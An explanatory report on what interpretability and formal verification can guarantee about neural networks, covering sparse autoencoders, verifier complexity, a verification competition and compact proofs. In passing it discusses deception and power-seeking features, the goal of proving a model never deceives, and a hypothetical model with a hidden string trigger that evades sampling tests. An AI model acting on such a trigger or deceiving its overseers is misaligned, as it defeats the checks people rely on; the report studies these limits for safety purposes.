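# What Can Be Guaranteed About Neural Networks, and the False Confidence That Partial Explanations Create

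## What an explanation and a guarantee of a neural network are

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by looking inside it. Neural networks write chatbot answers, label medical images and predict the shapes of proteins. Developers design the training process, but the networks learn how to do these tasks through training, not from a procedure written by a programmer. People deciding whether to rely on such a network want to know what it will do in situations nobody has tried yet, and an explanation of its inner workings seems an obvious place to look. How much assurance that explanation can give depends on what we mean by "explanation" and "guarantee".

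### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations. Its input, such as a picture or a piece of text, enters as a list of numbers and passes through a series of layers, each made up of many units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and usually applies a simple function to the total, such as the ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The outputs of a layer's neurons, called activations, are the input to the next layer and change with the network's input. Training runs the network on examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, after which the weights stay fixed. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, works on tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score for every token that might come next.

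Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a researcher with access to a model has every weight exactly, can repeat any experiment perfectly and can change any internal value, but still does not understand the system. Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, compares the weights to a compiled program that never had source code in his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover something like source code from the weights.

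The units of the recovered code are features. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a curve in an image or the grammatical gender of a word. Sometimes a single neuron represents a feature, but often a direction does. The activations of a layer with 512 neurons are a point in a 512-dimensional space, and the further the point lies along a feature's direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the whole activation as a sum, $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, where each $W$ is a feature's direction and each $x$ its strength. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that researchers use the word "feature" both for the property of the input and for the neuron or direction inside the model. This matters because a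 researcher can find a real direction and attach the wrong property to it.

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks that had to encode five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely present, the network encoded all five, because rare features seldom occur together and so seldom interfere. Superposition would explain why some neurons respond to unrelated things, such as a well-known neuron in an image model that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Whether it explains such neurons in large networks is now disputed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata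 argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the classic examples, and that most neurons in modern language models have one main function.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to produce a particular behaviour. Olah describes an image model with a car detector built from earlier detectors, whose weights make it respond to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom.

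If features do overlap, something has to pull them apart. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features at a time. The version in Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, takes an activation vector $x$, computes $c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b)$, and rebuilds the vector as $\hat{x} = M^{T}c$. Each row of $M$ is a candidate feature direction, and each entry of $c$ is the strength of that direction on this input. Training minimises

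$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1 .$$

The squared term is the copying error. The term with $\alpha$ penalizes activity in $c$, which pushes the autoencoder to use few directions at once. Researchers call the set of rows of $M$ a dictionary.

Finding a direction that correlates with a property does not show that the network uses it. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes an image model in which one layer detects snouts, fur and eyes. Together these predict a dog's head so well that a researcher looking for a "dog head detector" will seem to find one in that layer, although the network doesn't build it until the next. To test whether the network uses a component, researchers therefore intervene on it. Ablation removes a component's activity to see what changes. When Cunningham and colleagues subtracted a direction that was active on apostrophes, the score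 for "s" as the next token fell the most, as expected of a feature that helps to complete "let's". Patching replaces a component's activity with activity from another input. The same researchers ran a model on a sentence in which Alice goes to the store with Bob and gives a snack to somebody, swapped in feature values from a run with Vanessa in Bob's place, and measured how close the predictions came to those of the Vanessa run.

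Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network does, as opposed to how plausible it sounds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match too. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) cite a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. The network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which combine waves of different frequencies, whereas a person would add and carry. An explanation based on adding and carrying would have predicted the network's correct answers but described none of its internal computation.

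### What a guarantee consists of

A guarantee is a statement that a network has a stated property on a stated set of inputs, with a stated degree of certainty. For a network that reads road signs, one guarantee might be that it labels a certain photograph "stop sign" and keeps that label for every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most 1% in brightness. The property is the label, the set is all those slightly altered images, and the guarantee allows no exceptions. Another might be that, on photographs drawn at random from last year's dashboard cameras, the network misses fewer than one stop sign in a thousand, with 95% confidence. Neither guarantee implies the other. A network could meet the first and still miss a sign with snow on it, or meet the second and still mislabel a photograph after an invisible change.

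Even choosing the property to guarantee is hard for the behaviour that worries people most. Olah would like to be able to state that a model will never deliberately do some harmful thing in any situation. But *Interpretability Dreams* says it is very unclear how to define "deliberate". It also says that machine learning normally deals in averages over a distribution of inputs, whereas this property concerns the worst case and inputs unlike any in training.

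The claim can have one of four grades of strength. One grade is a worst-case proof, which holds for every input in the stated set. A person or a program called a verifier derives it from the network's weights. If the derivation is sound, two things can still go wrong for the user. The network may receive an input outside the set, or the user may have chosen the wrong property to prove.

A sampling bound is a statistical limit on the failure rate, inferred from running the network on randomly drawn inputs. Suppose the true failure rate is $p$. One random test passes with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent tests all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. A clean run becomes surprising, in the usual sense of having less than a 5% chance, once

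$$(1-p)^n < 0.05, \quad\text{that is, roughly,}\quad p > \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. So if 10,000 random tests show no failure, the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The confidence belongs to the procedure: were the true rate any higher, fewer than one such run in twenty would come out clean.

That bound still allows about 300 failures in a million uses. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, each judged correctly. The bound also holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. A model that misbehaves whenever a prompt contains a particular string of twenty random characters would pass 10,000 tests drawn from ordinary conversation, and would pass three million too. The bound would be correct for ordinary conversation, but it would not limit how often the model fails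 for someone who knows the string.

A heuristic estimate is a best guess about a network's behaviour, deduced from its weights and open to revision when somebody finds more structure. Suppose a harmful output requires two components to be active together, and each is active on one input in a thousand. If we have no reason to think they are related, we would estimate the failure rate at one in a million, and 10,000 tests are too few to establish a rate that low. If we then find from the weights that both components respond to the same feature, the estimate rises towards one in a thousand. The first estimate was reasonable given what we knew, though it wasn't a proof. Such methods are attractive because they might still do better than sampling on rare failures.

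Most interpretability research so far has produced explanations that people judge. A researcher names some features, traces a circuit, ablates a few components, and concludes that the model works in a certain way and is or is not likely to misbehave. This work can be careful, but it gives no numerical measure of how strong the explanation is, so its strength depends on who judges it.

The grades rank claims only by how firmly they hold, so a proof about a tiny set of inputs may be less useful to someone than a sampling bound over the inputs they will encounter.

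### Enumerative safety

The hope behind much of this research was that an explanation could lead to something near the top of that scale. Cunningham and colleagues call this idea enumerative safety and trace it to *Toy Models of Superposition*. It means explaining a model's computations in terms of a complete list of its features, and thereby guaranteeing that the model will not do dangerous things such as deceive. A language model has too many possible inputs to check one at a time, but its features, however numerous, might be few enough to check. Olah called the idea a "spiritual North Star" and acknowledged that nobody was close to achieving it.

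A model that can follow a novel about a swindler has to represent deceit somehow, so the check cannot simply be that no feature on the list concerns deception. Elhage and colleagues recognized this and set a subtler aim of showing that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. Anthropic's researchers later found features for deception, power seeking and dangerous information in Claude 3 Sonnet. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that these features influence the model's outputs. It also states that their existence alone should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, and that the work does not show any feature to be useful for safety.

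If the list covers 90% of a model's features and every one of them checks out, that does not provide 90% of the assurance that no feature does harm, because one harmful feature in the missing tenth would make the claim false. Testing a random sample of inputs supports a conclusion about the untested ones because every failure had a fair chance of turning up. If the list were also a random draw, it would include a lone dangerous feature nine times in ten. But a dictionary of features is not drawn at random. The autoencoder's training rewards it for copying frequent and strong activity, and omitting a feature that is rarely active adds almost nothing to the error.

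Cunningham and colleagues trained their autoencoders on between 5 and 50 million activation vectors, one per token. Olah guessed offhand that his own name appears about once in a hundred million tokens. A feature that rare would appear, on average, 0.5 times in the largest of those training sets. Olah said he feared a direction that is very rarely active and on which the model behaves quite differently. A partial list of features and ordinary testing are both most likely to miss behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances, so the two kinds of evidence do not make up for each other's gaps.

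The idea of a "complete" list of features may also have no definite meaning. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, argues that going through all the features makes sense only on a strong version of the view that networks are made of features, and that the strong versions are probably untrue. Williams and colleagues observe that autoencoders with different settings split the same activity into more or fewer features, with no principled way to choose between the lists, and they doubt that a single correct decomposition exists. If they are right, a researcher who finishes a list has no standard for calling it complete.

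Elhage and colleagues had noted that in a network without superposition, one can list the features by going through the neurons. If Cammarata's position holds up, the remaining problem would be to describe each neuron correctly, including its weak activations. By Cammarata's own preliminary count, a few per cent of neurons still cannot be described, so a complete list of features could still leave some of them unexplained.

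Two of the largest groups in the field have moved away from the original aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how their team at Google DeepMind turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it can measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic, from trying to fully understand networks to work likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

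### Partial explanation and false confidence

Every explanation of a large network today is partial, covering only some of the network's parts, inputs or behaviour. One way to test for this is to replace part of the network with its explanation and see whether the network performs worse. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, with their autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The model's perplexity, roughly the effective number of candidates for each next token, rose from 25 to 40, so the reconstruction had left out information the model was using.

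A partial explanation is a problem only when someone takes it for more than it is. False confidence is believing that you understand a model better than your predictions about it show when tested. This draws on Sharkey and colleagues, who define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. On that view, a feeling of insight does not count as understanding until someone tests it. In such a test, one group sees an explanation and a comparable group does not. Both groups then predict what the model will do on the same new inputs and say how sure they are. If the explanation raises average confidence from 60% to 90% but the share of correct predictions only from 60% to 65%, it has produced 5 points of understanding and 25 points of false confidence.

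The same test works on the description of a single feature. Cunningham and colleagues had one language model describe a feature from samples of text and another use the description to predict the feature's activity on further samples. They scored the description by the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Of the first five features in one dictionary, the one described as words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, and "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, slightly worse than no description. Each score is based on only 640 tokens, so it is noisy. Still, a reader could not tell from the wording which of the three descriptions to trust. Even a good label can mislead, since the apostrophe feature is active only on apostrophes but not on all of them, and other features in the dictionary respond to cases like "I'll"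 and "don't".

The source of the test inputs matters as much here as it does for a sampling bound. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq suggests that one could destroy 95% of the circuits in GPT-4, a large OpenAI model, without changing its output very much, since the remaining 5% might be enough to get the most common predictions roughly right. This is a conjecture, and nobody has counted GPT-4's circuits. But if it is even approximately true, someone who understood only that 5% could predict the model well on everyday text, and so pass a test made of such text, while knowing almost nothing about the other 95%.

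## What automatic verification can prove, and at what cost

A verifier searches for a worst-case proof by calculation alone. Nobody has to explain what any neuron represents, so a plausible but wrong explanation can't invalidate the proof. The method is limited by how much calculation it needs and by the need to state the property mathematically.

### Bounds and cases

Consider a network with one input, $x$, between −1 and 1, and two neurons whose outputs it adds up:

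$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

Suppose we want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which calculates a lower and an upper limit for each operation in the network in turn. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, so does $-x$, and each ReLU output lies between 0 and 1. Their sum therefore lies between 0 and 2. These limits are correct but too loose to prove the claim, even though the true maximum is 1. They are loose because interval arithmetic doesn't account for both neurons having the same input $x$. It includes the case where both outputs are 1, although one requires $x = 1$ and the other $x = -1$.

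Splitting on the sign of $x$ recovers the true maximum. If $x$ is zero or more, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first outputs $x$, so $y = x$, which is at most 1. If $x$ is negative, $y = -x$, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, which proves the claim.

Modern verifiers put off splitting by bounding each neuron with a sloping line. Between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is at most $(x+1)/2$, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ is at most $(1-x)/2$. Adding the two bounds cancels $x$ and gives $y \le 1$ without splitting. But the lines are approximate. At $x = 0$ they give an upper bound of 1 when $y$ is 0, and in a deep network this slack builds up from layer to layer until the verifier has to split anyway.

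If the claim had been that $y$ never exceeds 0.9, a verifier could have disproved it with a counterexample, such as $x = 1$. A run ends with a proof, a counterexample, or a timeout, and a timeout is not evidence against the network.

Verifiers run out of time because the number of cases they must check can grow exponentially. A ReLU neuron is undecided when the bounds on its input include both positive and negative numbers, so the verifier cannot tell whether the neuron passes its input on or outputs zero. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that this either-or choice at each activation function makes the search grow exponentially, while the rest of the network consists of linear formulas that standard methods solve easily. Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so $n$ of them can require up to $2^n$.

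*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, introduced an influential verifier and tested it on the networks of ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons. If all were undecided, there would be $2^{300}$ cases, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Reluplex delayed each split until it was unavoidable, which let it handle networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could. A verifier can also drop a whole group of cases as soon as its bounds prove the property for all of them, so it usually checks far fewer than $2^n$ cases.

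### Why no verifier is fast on every network

Even a cleverer algorithm is unlikely to avoid the doubling on every network, because the verification problem is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether some input satisfies one list of linear inequalities while its output satisfies another. If the second list describes bad outputs, the answer "no" is a worst-case proof of safety. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if a computer could also quickly translate every other problem in NP into it. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that the verification problem meets both conditions. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) found flaws in both parts of their proof and repaired them.

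For the first half, Katz and colleagues used the bad input itself as the evidence, since anyone can run the network on it and check the output. But an input is a list of real numbers, and they gave no limit on how many digits those numbers might need. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once these are fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming quickly finds a bad input with that pattern or shows that there is none. Their argument also shows that if any bad input exists, one of manageable length does, and that verification is fast for networks with a fixed number of ReLUs, however many purely linear parts they have. The difficulty therefore comes from the ReLUs.

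The second half translates a problem already known to be NP-complete, 3SAT, into a network. A 3SAT puzzle has variables that are true or false and a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". The question is whether some assignment satisfies every clause. Give each variable an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Then $1 - x$ computes "not", and

$$\mathrm{or}(x_1, x_2, x_3) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$$

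equals 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. Add up the outputs for $m$ clauses, and the total reaches $m$ exactly when the assignment satisfies them all. Anyone who could quickly decide whether the network can output $m$ could quickly solve 3SAT.

The catch is that a network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. The clauses "A or A or A" and "not A or not A or not A" contradict each other, yet an input of ½ makes both output 1. Katz and colleagues added a component that was supposed to rule out such half-truths, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it lets them through. Their replacement is

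$$\mathrm{bool}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12,$$

which is zero only when $x$ is 0 or 1. It is the two-neuron network from above, shifted sideways and down by a half. Requiring it to be zero for every variable completes the translation. (Katz and colleagues had also repaired this half, in a different way, in a later version of their paper.) Sälzer and Lange went on to show that verification remains NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

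Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, the theorem rules out an algorithm that is fast on all ReLU networks. But a trained network, such as one that reads road signs, might be much easier to verify than the networks in the proof, which encode logic puzzles. Difficulty also depends on more than the function a network computes. A tool called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it gives exactly the same outputs but has more undecided neurons, which makes it harder to verify. We therefore need experiments to find out how hard trained networks are to verify.

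### What verifiers handle now

The broadest recent experiment is an annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit, typically between 20 seconds and 20 minutes. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. α,β-CROWN combines sloping-line bounds with case splitting. A deliberately simple entry that looks for counterexamples and computes such bounds, but never splits, proved only 544 properties. Splitting clearly helps, though part of that gap must come from other differences between the programs.

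The 94% applies to problems that participants proposed, not to networks in general. A group of problems enters the main track if at least half of the participants vote for it. This selection may raise the figure, but some proposers had also removed the problems that a simple method could solve, which lowers it.

The largest network with a listed size is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 problems involve changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty, however, because another group includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. The competition also has a group of small vision transformers, which share their basic design with the large language models behind chatbots but have about 70,000 parameters rather than billions. They have two or three layers and classify about 60%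 of ordinary test images correctly. Their designers made them shallow and narrow, and replaced one standard component, because transformers are hard to verify.

The properties are all inequalities on a network's numerical inputs and outputs. Many concern local robustness, meaning that an image's label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a set amount. Others require that a network's estimate of an engine part's remaining life move in the right direction as sensor readings change, or that a controller keep a simulated drone stable. No one knows how to write "the model does not deceive its user" as a list of inequalities.

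Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. One group of problems uses image classifiers that Kaulen trained for this purpose. The best of them on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, labels 85% of test images correctly. For 60% of test images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label is right and stays the same under any change of up to 2/255 per pixel value. For changes of up to 8/255, it could prove this for at most 35% of images, and accuracy on unaltered images was only about 57%. Even on these networks, the verifier exceeded its limit of 1,000 seconds per property on 2,994 of 60,000 properties.

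A verifier can itself have bugs. The organisers counted 955 wrong or unsupported answers from one entry, whose author blamed a last-minute bug. They also counted 94 from the tool that came fourth overall and one from the winner. They can detect a false proof when another tool finds a counterexample, or when the problem's designer already knew the answer. One group of problems therefore has counterexamples planted where ordinary searches are unlikely to find them. Another consists of 100 3SAT puzzles turned into networks, much as in the hardness proof, half solvable and half not. A false proof on an ordinary problem could still go unnoticed. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output its proof, so that a simpler program can check it.

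The competition counts some results as proofs that are not worst-case proofs in this report's sense. An entry called SobolBox samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs and reports success if none violates the property. Its author describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound", but the competition counted 204 of them as proved properties. Many verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so an input very close to the boundary can be safe in the proof and unsafe on the computer, or the reverse.

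### Circuits with guarantees

A verifier can also check an explanation. If it can prove that a circuit matches the network on a whole region of inputs, it has proved the explanation for the worst case in that region, at least as far as outputs are concerned.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows that finding the circuit in the first place is also hard. Its results concern multi-layer perceptrons, the plain layered networks defined earlier. One problem is to find at most $u$ neurons that, on their own, reproduce the network's output on a single input. Checking a proposed circuit takes one run, but a network with $N$ neurons has $2^N$ subsets, and many versions of the search are NP-hard. The search remains hard even in shallow networks. The hard versions examined in the paper also stay hard if we accept a circuit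 close to the smallest size, or a method that is right only most of the time. If the circuit must match the network on every possible input, even checking a proposed circuit becomes a verification problem.

An easier goal is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, one that works and contains at least one component whose removal breaks it. The search puts the components in order and tests the circuit with different numbers of them removed from the front. The circuit works with none removed and fails with all removed, so at some point removing one more component must break it. By halving the range at each step, the search finds such a point in about ten tests for a thousand components. However, the rest of the circuit may be full of components that do nothing.

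These are again worst-case results. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that researchers know little about which instances arise in practice, and that existing methods often give conflicting or unfaithful circuits, as one would expect if the problem were hard. The second reason seems weak, because two methods can also give conflicting circuits when they use different definitions of a good circuit.

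Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, build the verifier into the search. They start with the whole network, go through its components from the last layers to the first, and remove a component only if the verifier, α,β-CROWN, certifies that the remaining circuit still satisfies the guarantee.

One guarantee is input robustness, which covers every image whose pixel values each differ by at most $\epsilon$ from those of one of a few chosen images. A circuit is input-robust if, with every component outside it set to zero, its output stays within a tolerance $\delta$ of the full network's output on all of these images. Verifiers normally handle one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into a single larger network with a shared input. The verifier then tries to prove that the two halves of the larger network's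 output never differ by more than $\delta$ on these images.

Ordinary measures of circuit faithfulness are very sensitive to the values given to components outside the circuit. Zero is an arbitrary choice, and a component may never take that value. For robust patching, Hadad and colleagues instead require the circuit to work with the values these components take on every image in the region. To check this, they run the full network on an image that varies within the region, copy the outside components' activations into the circuit, and run the circuit on the original image.

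The last guarantee is minimality, which comes in several strengths. Hadad and colleagues illustrate them with a toy network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. Its six components compute $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and 0, where $\oplus$ is 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. The network combines all six with $\oplus$. The repeated terms cancel, so the output is $x_2$.

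- The whole network is quasi-minimal, because removing the first component breaks it, although removing the last changes nothing.
- The first three components form a locally minimal circuit: removing any one breaks it, but removing the second and third together does not.
- The second and fourth form a subset-minimal circuit, since $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$ and no smaller part of the pair works.
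- The first component alone is the smallest possible circuit.

The last two circuits match the network on every input but share no components. So even a complete proof that a circuit reproduces a network's outputs does not show that the circuit is the only explanation, or the one a researcher had in mind.

One pass through the components finds a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a working circuit can never break it. Hadad and colleagues prove that this holds when they require both kinds of robustness over suitable regions, assuming that some single input could produce any mixture of activations from different inputs. This assumption is strong, and the two-neuron network at the start of this section violates it, because $x = 1$ makes the first neuron output 1 and $x = -1$ makes the second output 1, but no input does both. The guarantees of input robustness and robust patching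 do not depend on this assumption.

They tested the method on four small vision models, whose inputs were handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs (CIFAR-10), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway images for aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet). The components were single neurons in the digit model and convolutional filters in the other three. Each filter looks for one pattern across the whole image. They made at least 100 circuits for each model, each from three images. For comparison, they ran the same search with an ordinary check that compared the circuit and the network only on those three images. They then used the verifier to test whether these ordinary circuits were also input-robust.

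| Model | Components in the network | Average size, ordinary circuit | Ordinary circuits that were input-robust | Average size, certified circuit | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

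The ordinary search took less than a second. The certified circuits were all robust by construction, so the informative results are how often the ordinary circuits failed and how few extra components were needed to prevent this. On the digits, a certified circuit contained on average four neurons that its ordinary counterpart lacked, and was missing fewer than one that the ordinary circuit had. The ordinary circuits were therefore mostly right but incomplete, which a test on the original images could not reveal.

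The comparison is a little unfair to ordinary methods, since a researcher could also test a circuit on altered images without proving anything. The failure rate also depends on the measure. On the digits, 19% of ordinary circuits kept the correct digit's score within the tolerance, but 73% kept at least half of the correct digit's original lead over the runner-up.

For patching, Hadad and colleagues compared certified circuits with ordinary ones made by setting the missing components to zero or to their average values. Between 33% and 63% of the ordinary circuits passed the verifier's test, depending on the model and the method. These percentages exclude cases in which the verifier ran out of time, which made up 31% of cases on CIFAR-10. The certified CIFAR-10 circuits for patching contained an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters, too many to explain much.

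Circuits also grow whenever the region does. On the digits, increasing $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the average size of an input-robust circuit from 16 to 29 of the 34 neurons. On the taxiing model, doubling the region's width raised the average to 7.9 of the 8 filters. The full network matches itself on all inputs, so one can always get the guarantee by keeping the whole network, but this simplifies nothing. Compact proofs, which start from a human explanation, face the same trade-off.

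Hadad and colleagues used blocking sets to find out how close their circuits were to the smallest possible size. A blocking set is a group of neurons whose removal leaves no working circuit, so every working circuit must include at least one neuron from each blocking set. The smallest number of neurons that can meet this requirement is a lower limit on the size of any working circuit. On the digit model, some circuits from the ordinary one-pass search reached this limit, so they were as small as possible. The limit assumes, as before, that adding components never breaks a working circuit. Even for this tiny model, listing blocking sets of up to three neurons took thousands of calls to the verifier for each image.

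### The dispute over proving whole systems safe

A proof that small pixel changes won't alter a network's label for an image guarantees far less than a proof that an AI system will not harm anyone. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro nevertheless argue in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is the only way to control AI with general human-level abilities. They rely partly on the fact that a proof can be very hard to find but easy to check, so a powerful, untrusted AI could search for the proof and a small, trusted program could check it. They also hope that interpretability will let people extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify than the network.

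*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a more general scheme with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier could check each plan or program that the AI produces before anyone uses it, without looking inside a large network. That would avoid much of the problem of scale, but the guarantee would then depend mostly on the world model and the specification.

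Andrew Dickson criticizes this part of the scheme in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson argues that a proof about symbols applies to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it correctly. For the dangers people fear most from advanced AI, such as engineered diseases, no one has a model accurate enough to prove anything useful, or could measure the starting conditions in enough detail. For example, proving that a machine that makes DNA to order will never make anything harmful would require predicting what an arbitrary sequence would do inside a human body.

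The difficulty already arises in the competition problems, which are far simpler than engineered diseases. The drone controller comes with a small neural network that approximates how the drone moves, so the proof is about the approximation. In a power grid benchmark, the designers acknowledge that the disturbances they verify against do not exactly match physical laws. In another benchmark, the verifier must prove that a classifier gives the same answer however someone rephrases a sentence, such as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. The designers turn the sentence and some automatically generated rewordings into lists of numbers, treat each list as a point, and draw the smallest box that contains them all. The proof covers every point in the box, including points that correspond to no sentence, but it may miss a rewording that was not generated.

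Defenders of the scheme reply that a world model need not be exact. It can include uncertainty, in which case the verifier proves an upper limit on the probability of harm, or it can err on the side of caution, just as engineers design a bridge for more than its expected load. The system can also detect events that the model did not allow for and switch to a simpler, safer mode. These are reasonable answers where people understand what they are modeling well enough to know which errors are cautious. Bridge engineers know that a heavier load is worse, but for an arbitrary DNA sequence, or a conversation that might manipulate somebody, we often don't know which assumptions are the cautious ones.

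Their other reply is to prove something narrower. The maker of a DNA machine might prove only that it will never make a sequence missing from an approved list, rather than that its products are harmless. That is a claim about software and hardware, where formal proof has a better record, and AI may make such proofs easier to produce. Over two months, two researchers had Anthropic's Claude Code write Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 problems, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. But whoever approves the DNA machine's list would still have to judge which sequences are safe. If they approve a dangerous one, the machine can make it and the proof will still hold.

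## Proofs built from reverse-engineered networks

A verifier splits a problem into cases without any account of what the network's parts do. Someone who understands how the network does its task may be able to choose better cases and so write a shorter proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on small transformers that output the largest of K numbers. They also proposed treating a short proof of a strong claim as evidence that the explanation behind it is good.

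### How the network finds the largest number

In the main experiment, each sequence has four numbers (K = 4) from 0 to 63. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks of the same design from different random seeds. Each network was trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible ones, and average accuracy across all possible sequences was 99.92%. They also trained another 604 networks on sequences of 5, 10 or 20 numbers.

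The networks have one layer, no ReLU neurons and a single attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. The head gives each number in the sequence a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs a weighted average of the information it extracts from each number. Gross and colleagues reverse-engineered one network with standard interpretability methods, then checked their findings on all 151.

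The researchers found that a number's attention weight is multiplied by about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1. In the sequence 12, 38, 7, 40, the number 40 gets about twelve times the weight of 38, or 92% of the total. The head also copies what it attends to, so 40 receives the highest output score. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only one sequence in 7,000. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers removed the part of the attention scores that depends on position, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. The last number also slightly affects the output through a path that bypasses the head.

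### Fewer cases, looser bounds

Each proof has two parts. One is a program that takes a network's weights and returns a percentage. The other is a pen-and-paper argument that, whatever the weights, this percentage is never higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network completes the proof, and the proof's length is the number of arithmetic operations in that run. The argument assumes exact arithmetic, and accounting for rounding errors remains future work. There were 102 such programs, 100 of them variants of one design.

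The brute-force program runs the network on all $64^4$, or 16,777,216, sequences, which gives the exact accuracy in about a minute. But each number added to the sequence multiplies the number of possible sequences by 64, so for K = 20 the program would need about $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020.

The "cubic" proof avoids this explosion by using the fact that the head outputs an average. Take the sequence 25, 12, 40, 7. An average is never worse than its worst component, so we can replace 25 and 12 with two copies of whichever pulls the output further from 40. If the network still outputs 40, it must also output 40 for the original sequence. The program therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are fewer than $64^3$, or 262,144, such combinations, however long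 the sequence. The program also assumes the worst order for each combination, which loses little accuracy because position hardly matters.

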